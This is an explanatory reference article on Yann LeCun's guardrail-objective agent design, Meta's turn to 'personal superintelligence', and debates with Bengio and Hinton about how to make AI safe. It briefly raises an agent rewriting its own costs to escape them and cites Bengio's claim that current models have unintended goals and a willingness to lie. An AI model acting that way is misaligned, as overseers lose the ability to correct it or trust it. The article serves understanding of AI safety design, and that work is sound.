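# Meta's guardrail objectives and its vision of personal superintelligence

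## What did Meta and its chief scientist propose, and what would count as an alignment target?

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, spends tens of billions of dollars a year on artificial intelligence. Two of its leading figures have publicly proposed quite different aims for advanced AI. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, proposed machines that choose their actions by minimising costs, including some fixed in advance to keep the machines safe, which he called guardrail objectives. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, proposed in July 2025 that everyone should have a "personal superintelligence", an AI agent of more than human ability that knows one person well and works towards that person's goals. His proposal reads more like a political programme than an engineering design like LeCun's. Both bear on what researchers call the problem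 of AI alignment.

### Language models, alignment and costs

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these on an enormous amount of text until the model predicts well. LeCun (2024) said in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, that typical models had between 1 billion and 500 billion parameters and learned from one to two trillion tokens. ChatGPT and Meta's own assistant run on language models.

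Aligning an AI system means making it pursue the goals that someone intends it to pursue. Training a model to predict text is not enough, because published writing includes abuse and falsehood as well as good advice, so developers train the model further. LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in *Learning Abstractions*. The model produces many answers, people rate them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. Experts may also write sample answers for the model to imitate. Whoever chooses the raters and tells them what a good answer is decides whose idea of "good" the system will follow. An alignment target specifies whose goals or welfare an AI system should serve, and how.

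A cost function takes a situation and returns a number that is larger when the situation is worse. For a thermostat that should hold a room at 20 degrees, the cost could be the square of the difference between the room's temperature and 20, which is 9 at 17 degrees and zero at 20. Engineers train nearly every AI system by adjusting its parameters to reduce the cost of its errors. A system can also compute costs while it is running. It predicts where each possible course of action would lead, computes the cost of each outcome, and chooses the course with the lowest cost. In the Harvard lecture, LeCun used the example of a trip from his New York office to Paris, where the cost is the remaining distance to Paris. His design relies on costs computed this way. A guardrail objective is a cost that engineers fix in advance and set high for predicted situations they judge unsafe.

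### LeCun's proposal, 2022 to 2025

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the methods behind today's AI. He told the Senate intelligence committee in the *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) that he joined Meta in 2013 and co-founded its research laboratory, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research). According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, he spent five years as FAIR's founding director and seven as chief AI scientist. He has also been a professor at New York University throughout this period.

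The design first appeared on Meta's website on 23 February 2022, when Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) described an agent with six modules. The central module is a world model, a learned model that predicts what state the world will be in after a given action. Another module computes the agent's "discomfort", and part of it is hard-wired so that later training can't change it. On 27 June, LeCun published the full version as a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022).

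Over the next two years, LeCun presented the idea at American universities in lectures titled *Objective-Driven AI*, where he also explained what it meant for safety. He spoke at MIT on 21 July 2023 (LeCun, 2023), the University of Washington on 24 January 2024 (LeCun, 2024) and Harvard on 28 March 2024. He defined guardrail objectives as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" on the MIT and Harvard slides. Currin (2024) reported in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* that more than 1,000 people came to hear him at Columbia that October.

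LeCun argued in part that language models could not be made reliable at all. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course for good. An answer *n* tokens long is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a hundred, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 500 tokens less than 1 per cent. LeCun concluded from this, at both MIT and Harvard, that such models were "doomed" and needed a major redesign. The formula holds only if every token carries the same independent risk and no later token can repair an earlier mistake. A system that checks and revises its drafts can repair earlier mistakes, so the formula does not apply to it. LeCun has since told Manyika that some systems produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, though he no longer counts these as pure language models.

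By the time of the Harvard lecture he was calling what he wanted to build advanced machine intelligence, or AMI. He required such a system to learn world models from its senses, have a lasting memory, plan its actions, and be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning here means the extra training that developers give a language model to improve its behaviour. In Paris in February 2025 he said, "We call this Advanced Machine Intelligence at Meta," according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

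### Meta's turn to superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

The company briefly used the same language. On 11 June 2025 it released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained mostly on video, and Meta's *Our New Model Helps AI Think Before it Acts* (2025) called advanced machine intelligence "our ultimate goal".

Nineteen days later, on 30 June, Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work around a different goal. He told employees that a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, would take over the company's AI efforts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta 'Superintelligence' Group, More Hires* (2025). In the memo, which Fortune (2025) printed in full, Zuckerberg wrote that the division would work towards "personal superintelligence for everyone" and would contain the existing model and product teams, FAIR, and a new laboratory for the next generation of models. He put Alexandr Wang in charge as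 chief AI officer. Wang had run Scale AI, a data-labelling company in which Meta had just invested $14.3 billion. Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, would lead products and applied research. Zuckerberg also introduced eleven researchers, most of whom had worked for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Commercial pressure explains much of this. Llama 4, Meta's newest family of language models, had fallen short of expectations, and the company planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion that year, largely on data centres, up from $28 billion in 2023. This spending was a bet on large language models, which LeCun had spent two years telling audiences to look beyond. In late July, Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, chief scientist of the superintelligence group, reporting to Wang. LeCun kept his title, so Meta now had two chief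 scientists with different ideas of where the field should go.

Zuckerberg announced the new aim on 30 July 2025 in a short letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. On 19 November, LeCun told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reported that Meta intended to become its partner. LeCun is executive chairman of the company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Smith (2025) reported that a valuation of about $3.5 billion was under discussion that December, before the company had launched. By the spring of 2026 it had raised $1.03 billion, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. At a conference in July 2026, LeCun again called large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in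 *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published a second, much longer letter of about 6,500 words, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that alignment should help people pursue their many different goals and should not be "a method of enforcing a centralized dogma" (quoted in Sunnetci 2026, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*). On the same day Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that anyone can download and run. In *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, Griffin and Wagner contrasted the release with the company's general shift over the previous year towards models that it keeps to itself and charges for.

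### Did Meta ever adopt LeCun's design?

LeCun developed guardrail objectives while working at Meta and lectured on them under Meta's name, but the documents are fairly clear evidence that the objectives were never Meta's policy.

Meta AI publicised the design in a February 2022 post, calling it "our research vision" and saying it was sharing the ideas early, before there were results, hoping to start a discussion among researchers. It also listed unsolved problems, including how to train the critic (the module that predicts future costs) and how to build the configurator (the module that sets up all the others for a task). It described the whole effort as having "no guarantees of success", language that companies do not use for policy.

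Meta came closest to adopting LeCun's proposal in its posts of June 2025. In addition to the newsroom's "ultimate goal", Meta AI's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) presented the model as the next step towards AMI. The launch of a research model is weak evidence that Meta also took on LeCun's safety principle, even though he had by then made safety by design one of the requirements for AMI. Meta released a world model, the part of LeCun's design that predicts, and a company can want machines that predict and plan without committing itself to any particular safety cost. heise online's *Meta publishes V-Jepa 2* described AMI as an approach that FAIR was developing alongside Meta's work on artificial general intelligence, the goal Meta shared with its large competitors.

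Zuckerberg did not mention LeCun, AMI or guardrail objectives in the reorganisation memo or in the letter of 30 July 2025. When LeCun left Meta, he wrote in a statement quoted by Storyboard18 that he would continue a "research programme" pursued with colleagues at FAIR, New York University "and beyond". AMI Labs' stated aim is now "controllable and safe" systems. Meta could have an internal rule that has left no public trace, but on the public evidence, guardrail objectives were a researcher's proposal that the company was glad to publish. Nothing shows that Meta ever required one of its products to use them.

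LeCun and Zuckerberg made separate proposals, and neither presented his as a development of the other's.

### A test for alignment targets

The two proposals are hard to compare directly, because LeCun wrote mostly about how a machine gets its aims and Zuckerberg mostly about whose aims those should be. To compare them, this reference uses its own test, which is not an established standard in the field. Under this test, a statement about what AI should aim at counts as an alignment target to the extent that it answers five questions.

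1. Whose goals count? The candidates include the person using the system, the company running it, the people whom its actions affect, and humanity in general. LeCun told his MIT audience that objective-driven systems would be "subservient to humans". An engineer who set out to build one would still have to ask which humans.

2. What does the system do for them? It might carry out their instructions, work out what they really want, or promote their welfare. These come apart quickly. If a man who has asked for help to stop gambling tells his agent to place a bet, an agent that follows instructions places it, and an agent that looks after his welfare may not.

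3. What wins when goals conflict? Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight and the company that runs the agent earns a commission on a dearer one. Or suppose that the cheapest way to get what the user wants is to deceive a third person. A statement that covers only the cases where everyone's interests agree gives no guidance in the cases where people need it.

4. How does the aim get into the system? Engineers might write it as a cost, train it in through human ratings, or rely on product rules and terms of service. Without some such route the aim is only a hope. The choice of route also matters because each can go wrong in its own way: engineers can write a cost badly, and raters can reward an answer that merely sounds right.

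5. What observation would show failure? If its author would accept any behaviour at all as consistent with the aim, the aim rules nothing out. A useful statement lets an outsider name in advance something the system might do that would count against it, and gives someone the means to look.

The test measures how far a statement commits the people who make it, not whether their aim is good. "Maximise the operator's revenue within the law, settle every conflict in the operator's favour, train on sales figures, and count a fall in sales as failure" answers all five questions, but hardly anyone would want to live with the result. Commitment comes first because critics cannot properly argue with an aim, or hold anyone to it, until they know what it is.

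## How would an agent with guardrail objectives decide what to do?

LeCun's proposal is most specific about how to give a machine an aim, which is to express it as a cost that the machine minimises when it acts. He set this out in the 2022 position paper, and his later lectures on guardrail objectives build on it. He wrote that almost all the ideas had appeared elsewhere, and engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s. His contribution was a way of combining the ideas.

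LeCun also preferred costs to rules because he judged an objective easier to engineer than a complete behaviour and less likely to break when conditions change. For example, a programmer could tell an office robot how to fetch coffee step by step, with instructions to leave the desk, go ten metres and turn left. That program fails if a trolley blocks the corridor. If the programmer instead writes a cost that falls when the coffee arrives, the robot can look for another way round.

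### What the agent learns and what engineers fix

LeCun divided the agent into six modules: perception, world model, cost, short-term memory, actor and configurator. He assumed all six would be differentiable, which means the agent can compute how much a small change in one module's output would raise or lower the final cost. It can then improve a plan in small steps, shifting each action in the direction that lowers the cost.

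The perception module learns to turn readings from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world. For the coffee robot, the estimate would include the robot's position and which doors are open, but could leave out the colour of the carpet.

The world model predicts the results of actions and fills in facts that the sensors miss. It learns mostly by watching and less often by acting. LeCun called it the most complex part of the architecture. He wanted it to predict an abstract description of the future rather than every pixel of the next video frame, and he named such models joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. When the future is uncertain, the world model should make several predictions. Meta AI gave the example of a driver who slows down at an intersection in case another car fails to stop.

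The cost module scores both present and predicted states. The intrinsic cost is the hard-wired part of the score, which engineers write. For a robot, LeCun suggested terms that rise with excessive force on its body, dangerous heat, a low battery or handling dangerous tools. He also suggested social terms, so that human praise would lower the cost and human pain would raise it. He wrote that the intrinsic cost "must be immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)". Otherwise the agent's behaviour might collapse or drift towards something bad. An agent that could rewrite its own costs could lower them without doing anything useful.

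The rest of the score comes from the critic, which learns from a short-term memory of past states, their times and their intrinsic costs. The critic takes an old state, predicts the intrinsic cost that followed some time later, and adjusts itself to reduce its squared error. If the robot has repeatedly left the charger early and run out of battery, the critic will learn to assign a high cost to leaving early. The agent then doesn't have to simulate the whole journey each time. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the design, compares changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people.

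The actor proposes actions, using a search procedure to look for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost and a learned policy for quick reactions.

The configurator sets up the other modules and chooses subgoals. LeCun called it the "most mysterious" part of his proposal and left open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

The configurator also weakens the claim that the intrinsic cost never changes. In the paper, the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate terms:

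IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

Engineers fix each term, but the configurator sets the weights *u* so that the agent can focus on different things at different times. A weight near zero would effectively switch off a term without altering it. LeCun warned that complex adjustment could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails", and he thought simple weighting might be appropriate there. But simple weighting still allows a low weight, so a builder who wanted a safety term to hold at all times would have to fix its weight as well.

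The inputs to a fixed intrinsic cost can also change, because it scores states that perception and the world model describe, and both of those modules learn. If further training changed how perception represents a person, a term that used to rise when the robot came too close to someone might stop rising. All this assumes that engineers can write suitable terms, but Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody yet knows how.

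### How the agent plans

When the agent has time to deliberate, it goes through a cycle that LeCun called Mode 2, after "System 2", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow thinking. For the coffee robot, the cycle would run as follows.

1. Perception estimates the present state: the robot is at a desk, and the coffee machine is at the far end of the floor.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as going through the kitchen and stopping at the machine.
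3. The world model predicts the state after each action.
4. The cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to bring the total down, and repeats the simulation and scoring until the total is low.
6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and then starts again from what it now perceives.

After every action, the memory stores the states and their costs, which the critic trains on. Engineers call the cycle model predictive control. They have traditionally worked out the model and the cost themselves, but LeCun wanted the agent to learn the world model and part of the cost.

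For long tasks, LeCun proposed several levels of planning. A high level predicts far ahead in little detail, and the state it plans to reach becomes the target for the level below. In his lecture example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top level plans to reach the airport, the next level plans to catch a taxi, and the lowest gets the traveller down to the street. He put guardrail costs at every level, so a sensible plan for the whole trip could not justify a dangerous taxi ride.

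The search may not find the best plan. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun recalled the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s that treated every problem as a search. Its inventors had not realised that most interesting problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, require searches too large to finish. An agent of LeCun's kind would therefore often act on the best plan it had found so far. It would have a predicted cost for that plan, and engineers could program it to stop if that cost was too high.

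### From intrinsic cost to guardrail objective

LeCun adopted the word "guardrail" gradually. In February 2022, Meta AI gave damage to the agent and the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" as examples of what the intrinsic cost would register. In slides for a colloquium that April, LeCun (2022) divided the cost module into an intrinsic cost and a critic. The June paper kept this division and mentioned safety guardrails only in passing.

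LeCun's slides at MIT in July 2023 used two sets of terms for costs. One slide divided them into hard-wired intrinsic costs and trainable costs, as in the paper. Others divided them into a task objective, which measures how far the predicted state is from the goal, and a guardrail objective, which keeps the agent safe. In his Harvard lecture eight months later, "intrinsic cost" appeared only as a label in the diagram of the modules. He also made a stronger claim for guardrails at Harvard, writing that they could make such systems safe "by construction", whereas at MIT he had written only that they could make them safe.

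The lectures changed what the intrinsic cost covers as well as its name. The 2022 paper sorts costs by whether engineers write them or the agent learns them, while the lectures sort them by purpose. Much of the paper's intrinsic cost had nothing to do with safety, including hunger, curiosity and the drive that gets a legged robot to stand up. A guardrail objective leaves these out but keeps the requirement that nothing may change it. The goal has a separate term, which has to change from task to task.

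Putting the paper's weighted sum together with the lectures' terms gives the decision rule. Let *s*₀ be the present state, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ a sequence of *n* actions, and *s*ₜ the state that the world model predicts after action number *t*. The agent chooses the actions that minimise

Σₜ ( T(sₜ) + w₁G₁(sₜ) + … + wₖGₖ(sₜ) ),  where sₜ = P(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

T is the task cost, G₁ to Gₖ are the guardrail costs, and each *w* is the weight on a guardrail. P is the world model. Σₜ means that the agent adds up the bracket over all steps from 1 to *n*.

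In his lecture diagrams, LeCun drew a single task cost but attached guardrail costs to every predicted state. The formula covers this case if T is zero until the last step. Guardrails have to cover the whole trajectory because, if they scored only the final state, a plan that knocked someone over in the corridor and then put coffee on the right desk could look perfect.

### Searching while running, compared with writing one word after another

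For a language model, the minimising happens in training. Once released, the model only adds one token after another, without comparing whole answers or scoring the one it is writing. LeCun says in LeCun and Manyika that "there's no search in a pure LLM."

In his design, training mostly teaches the agent to predict, and the agent decides what to do by running a new search each time it acts. He told both lecture audiences to abandon reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, in favour of model predictive control. He would use reinforcement learning only when a plan had not produced the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the critic.

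This makes a new rule easy to add. Suppose the office wants the robot to stay out of a meeting room while people are using it. Engineers add a guardrail term that is high when the robot is in an occupied room. If the world model already predicts where the robot will be and whether the room is occupied, the rule affects the next plan with no further training. Language model developers can also add a rule quickly by writing it into the text the model receives before it answers, and this often works. But the rule then only changes the probabilities of the next tokens, and the program does not check the finished answer against it.

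LeCun also noted that a language model does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question, while a search can run longer on a harder problem. This difference has narrowed now that language models can write out long reasoning before they answer. In LeCun and Manyika, he concedes that systems that choose among many candidate answers do "a very primitive form" of search, but he thinks a machine should search among abstract representations rather than strings of words.

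LeCun had already sketched a way to do this for conversation. In a system he presented at MIT, the search first plans an abstract representation of the whole answer by minimising a task cost together with several guardrail costs, which he listed as factuality, toxicity and style. A language model then turns that representation into words. LeCun wrote that such a system would need no fine-tuning on human ratings and that minimising the costs "gives guarantees". But the costs score only the planned representation, so they cannot catch a mistake that the language model makes while putting it into words. A factuality cost would also need some way of telling true answers from false ones, which is a large part of the original problem.

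Searching is slow, and LeCun gave his agent a single world model, so it could deliberate about only one task at a time. For everything else he proposed a faster mode, Mode 1, in which a policy module chooses an action from the present state without using the world model or the cost. After the agent's search has found a good sequence of actions, training adjusts the policy module until it produces nearly the same actions in a single pass. LeCun described this as acquiring a skill, and an agent could have many such policies running at once.

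In this faster mode, the robot moves without first computing the guardrail costs. The policy imitates actions that scored well when the agent did plan, so in a new situation it may do something that a search would have rejected. LeCun similarly criticizes language models for doing well on the questions they were trained for but sometimes failing on the endless variety of others. The policy could instead produce an initial plan for the search to improve, which LeCun suggests in the paper as a way to save time. The guardrails would then apply again, but the robot would lose some of the speed that the policy was meant to provide.

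### Two routes to the coffee

Whether a guardrail changes what the agent does depends on how its cost is added to the task cost. Suppose the office robot can take a short route through the kitchen or a long one round the outside. The short route takes 20 seconds, and the world model predicts a harm score of 0.3 because people are carrying hot drinks there. The long route takes 50 seconds and has a predicted harm score of 0. The task cost is one point per second, and the guardrail cost is the harm score times a weight *w*.

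The short route then costs 20 + 0.3*w* and the long route costs 50 whatever the weight.

| Rule | Short route | Long route | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 50 | 20 + 15 = 35 | 50 | Short |
| Weight 100 | 20 + 30 = 50 | 50 | Either |
| Weight 200 | 20 + 60 = 80 | 50 | Long |
| No predicted harm allowed | Forbidden | 50 | Long |

The weight converts harm into seconds. At a weight of 100, a harm score of 0.3 counts as much as 30 seconds, exactly the time the short route saves. A guardrail added to the sum this way is a soft penalty. It discourages harm, but the robot will still accept harm if that saves enough time.

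A guardrail can therefore stop keeping the robot out of the kitchen when the task changes, even if the guardrail and its weight stay fixed. At a weight of 120, the short route has a cost of 56, so the robot takes the long one. If a new door cuts the short route to 5 seconds, its cost falls to 41 and the robot goes through the kitchen, although the people there are in as much danger as before. The same happens if the task becomes more urgent and each second counts double. The short route then has a cost of 40 + 36 = 76 and the long one 100, so the robot again takes the short route.

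With a hard constraint, the agent instead discards every plan whose predicted harm is above a limit, then picks the remaining plan that scores best on its other objectives. With a limit of zero, the robot always takes the long route, however much time it would save by going through the kitchen. This is closer to what most people mean by a guardrail, but it can leave the robot with no allowed plan. If the long route also carried a small predicted harm, say 0.1, a limit of zero would forbid both routes, and the robot would need instructions for that case, such as waiting or calling for help. A soft penalty would still pick a route, choosing the long one at any weight above 150. Few real actions have a predicted harm of exactly zero, so engineers who use hard constraints usually have to decide how much risk to allow.

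LeCun's wording leaves it unclear whether guardrails are soft penalties or hard constraints. He defined guardrail objectives as terms in an objective, which makes them soft penalties, but on the MIT slide about conversation he wrote that guardrail costs "implement constraints". His preferred search method favours soft penalties because it improves a plan by following the slope of the cost, and a hard constraint, where the cost jumps from zero to infinity, has no slope to follow. LeCun accepted that costs with sudden jumps may need other methods, such as searching through a tree of possible actions.

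### When the world model is wrong

Both kinds of guardrail apply to predicted states. Suppose someone is standing behind the kitchen door, where the robot cannot see them, and the world model predicts a harm of 0 for the short route. The short route then has a total cost of 20 whatever the weight on harm, against 50 for the long one. The hard constraint also allows the short route because the predicted harm is zero, and the robot chooses it because it is faster. The robot opens the door into the person, although its engineers wrote the guardrail correctly.

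Planning again after every few actions gives some protection. If the door has a window and the robot sees the person as it approaches, it will predict harm the next time it plans and may turn back. This only helps if the robot can detect the error while it still has time to stop.

The world model could also predict more than one future. LeCun discussed several reasons why a prediction can fail, including sensors that capture only part of a scene and too little training data. He proposed giving the world model an extra input, called a latent variable, to represent whatever the agent does not know. Different values of this variable produce different predicted futures. The planner can then minimise the average cost over these futures, or take account of how widely the cost varies. In the lectures he also mentioned planning for the worst case.

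Whether a robot plans for the average or the worst case can change its route. Suppose the world model gives a one in ten chance that someone is behind the door, with a harm of 1 if so and 0 if not. The average harm is 0.1. At a weight of 200, the short route's average total is 20 + 200 × 0.1 = 40, so a robot that plans for the average goes through the door. The worst-case total is 20 + 200 = 220, so a robot that plans for the worst goes the long way. But someone might be standing behind almost any door, and a robot that always assumed so would rarely get anywhere.

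Neither method helps with a future that the world model never produces, and there may be too many futures to check. If the unknown can take two values at each step, a 20-step plan has more than a million possible futures. LeCun proposed pruning them, but the planner might drop the one with the person behind the door. By January 2026, researchers had built several planners on JEPA world models, but all of them used models that return a single prediction for each action, according to *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026). Huang proposed a version that predicts a range of futures.

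In both lectures, LeCun listed the problem among those still to solve, as planning with inaccurate world models and "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space". This conflicts with the next item on the list, because the agent also has to explore to correct its world model, and LeCun proposed built-in curiosity objectives to make it do so. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that a system that is unsure what an action will lead to should take the action, observe the result and correct its model if the prediction was wrong. His example is a baby dropping toys from a high chair. Near the kitchen door, the same uncertainty would be a reason to keep out, so the engineers would also have to decide where the robot may experiment.

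## Why did LeCun call safety an engineering problem?

LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe while they build it, as they did with aircraft. Many people who worry about advanced AI think researchers must instead work out how to align it before anyone builds it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to solve the alignment of superintelligent systems within four years. LeCun replied on Twitter that one cannot just "solve" alignment, let alone in four years. He wrote that nobody had solved safety that way for turbojets, cars, rockets or human societies either, because engineers make things reliable by refining them continuously.

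### The steps of the argument

LeCun has made his case in pieces, across talks, posts and interviews. Put together, it has four premises.

1. Language models have no objectives. They imitate the people who wrote their training text, so developers cannot make them reliably safe.
2. An agent that acts only by minimising costs can do nothing except pursue the goal people give it, within its guardrails.
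3. Engineers will get some guardrails wrong, but AI will improve gradually, so they will have time to find the faults and correct them.
4. A machine will not want to dominate people unless someone builds that desire into it.

LeCun concludes that making AI safe is part of making it work well, and that engineers don't need a general solution to alignment before they start.

LeCun bases the premise about domination on a comparison with animals. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that humans, baboons, chimpanzees and wolves have a hard-wired desire to dominate because they are social species. Orangutans are almost as intelligent as humans, he said, but they lack this desire because they are not social.

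A machine with no wish to dominate could still do harm. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run an institute that studies AI risk, replied to earlier remarks by LeCun that people feared an AI would damage human society incidentally while pursuing some other goal, and that he knew of nobody who feared a malevolent one. In a 2019 argument with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, published as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said this would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines yet "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them bad objectives with no safeguards. Critics replied that clever people could fail at this too, since nobody had shown how to write the safeguards. So the fourth premise gives LeCun's case little support by itself, and the case depends on the guardrails.

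### Why he distrusts language models

A language model gets its task from a prompt, the text it receives before it answers. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun in July 2025 called the prompt "a very weak specification" of an objective, because its effect depends entirely on how the model was trained. Suppose a shop instructs a model to help customers but never to refund more than £50. The model will usually comply if its training covered similar instructions. A customer who words the request unusually might still get more, and the shop cannot find the limit inside the model and fix it. Language models have objectives only during training, whereas an objective-driven agent would check each planned refund against its objectives.

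LeCun also said, at a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Eight months earlier he had called the same models intrinsically unsafe. He can hold both views if "unsafe" means that fine-tuning offers no guarantee, but an agent with a badly written guardrail offers no guarantee of safety either. A comparison of the two designs should include how often and how badly each one fails, and LeCun argues from the design without giving failure rates.

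### Should an AI have goals at all?

Yoshua Bengio, LeCun's fellow Turing Award winner, also thinks that today's language models are unsafe, but the two disagree about the remedy. By LeCun's account, Bengio told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives. LeCun disagreed in a post, reproduced in the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), saying he doubted that any system could do anything useful without an objective. He wrote that AI should have goals and that engineers should design it so that it must fulfil them and respect its guardrails.

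In *AI Scientists*, Bengio describes a system that would "completely avoid the issue of setting goals" and would not act in the world. It is modelled on an idealised scientist who tries to explain observations and keeps several theories open when the data fit more than one. If a doctor asked about a drug, Bengio's system might estimate a 70 per cent chance that the drug will help and a 5 per cent chance that it will damage the liver, and leave the decision to her. LeCun's agent would receive the goal of lowering the patient's blood pressure, with a guardrail against liver damage, and would choose the dose itself.

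Bengio's approach has an advantage here. His system gains nothing from either choice the doctor makes, so it has no reason to mislead her. Engineers don't need to list every possible harm in advance, because the system takes no action that an omission could make dangerous. If its theory is wrong, the doctor gets a bad forecast, but she can still question it before anyone takes a pill.

LeCun can reply that somebody has to act on the forecast. If a hospital connects the predictor to software that orders whichever treatment has the best forecast, it has built an agent with a goal, and the software containing that goal may get less scrutiny than the predictor. He would rather have engineers state the goal openly and put the guardrails beside it. Some jobs also leave no time for a person to decide. In LeCun and Manyika, he credits automatic emergency braking with a 40 per cent reduction in frontal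 collisions in Europe. A system that only told the driver how likely a crash was would often do so too late.

His claim that nothing is useful without an objective is too strong, though. A weather forecast is useful, and the program that produces it does not try to bring about any particular weather. Engineers train such a program with the objective of reducing its errors, but that is different from giving it a goal in the world. Bengio's system would also have a training objective but no goal in the world.

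Both designs also include a predictor with no goals. In LeCun's agent, this is the world model, and the goals come from the costs and the search. Bengio would build only the predictor wherever possible. He adds that his approach might provide "quantitative safety guarantees" for an AI that has to act. One could imagine LeCun's planner proposing actions and a predictor of Bengio's kind estimating the chance that each would do harm.

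LeCun and Bengio differ more sharply over what is wrong with current models. LeCun thinks the models have no objectives and only imitate people, while Bengio thinks they already have unintended drives and goals, along with a willingness to lie. If Bengio is right that training can produce goals nobody wrote, LeCun's agent could develop them too, because some of its parts are trained, including the critic and the policy for quick reactions.

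### Guardrails as laws and as instincts

In a 2023 TIME interview, LeCun said that engineers could hard-wire an AI's objectives so that it could not produce any output that broke its guardrails. He added that choosing the guardrails was not as difficult as people made out, because it was "somewhat similar to designing laws for people".

Legislators never write perfect laws, and countries manage by amending the bad ones. A guardrail would also bind more tightly than a law, because LeCun's agent could not decide to ignore a cost the way a driver can decide to speed. But people use judgment when they apply laws. A police officer may let a driver speed to hospital with a dying passenger, and a judge may rule that a tax scheme is illegal even though the law's wording seems to allow it. Nobody would make such judgments for LeCun's agent while it was planning. The agent searches for the plan with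 the lowest cost, so if a badly written guardrail allows a harmful plan with a low cost, a better search is more likely to find it.

LeCun later described the task as harder. He told Fridman that it was "not a simple problem", that it had no single solution and that nobody would have a mathematical proof of safety. In one answer in July 2025, he called the design of guardrails feasible but "not a solved problem", and repeated his Harvard claim that the architecture would be "safe by construction". At most, the construction ensures that the agent follows its guardrails, so safety also depends on what engineers put in them.

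In August 2025, LeCun named the guardrails he thinks matter most, in reply to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him. Hinton had told a conference in Las Vegas that people could not keep machines permanently subservient once the machines became more intelligent than people. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton proposed giving them "maternal instincts" instead, since a mother looks after her baby despite being far more capable.

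LeCun answered on LinkedIn that this was "a simplified version" of what he had been saying for years, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*. His two main guardrails were submission to humans and empathy, but an AI would also need many simple ones. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives his examples. A robot should not run people over, and it should not swing its arm near people, especially when holding a kitchen knife.

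He compared all these guardrails to instincts. He wrote that evolution hard-wired parents to care for their young and that, as a side effect, humans and many other species also protect helpless or cute animals, even some they might otherwise eat.

LeCun and Hinton disagree more than the phrase "a simplified version" suggests. LeCun put submission among his main guardrails just after Hinton had said that it would not work. A mother does not submit to her baby, and if the child reaches for the knife, she takes it away. An agent with both of LeCun's guardrails would need a rule about whether submission or empathy comes first when someone orders it to do something that would hurt that person. LeCun had suggested part of a rule to Fridman, which was to obey humans unless this hurts other humans, "within limits". That leaves out harm to the person giving the order, and most of the difficulty is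 in setting the limits. When Fridman said he had heard this before, LeCun replied, "maybe in a book". Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories very similar laws, and many of the plots are about what happens when the laws conflict.

LeCun's example of cute animals also shows an instinct working outside its original purpose. Parental care helps animals raise their own young, but it responds to signs such as helplessness, so people also rescue kittens. That is harmless, but an empathy cost that responded to signs of distress could make an agent help whoever seemed most upset, including a fraudster faking distress.

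### How far the turbojet comparison holds

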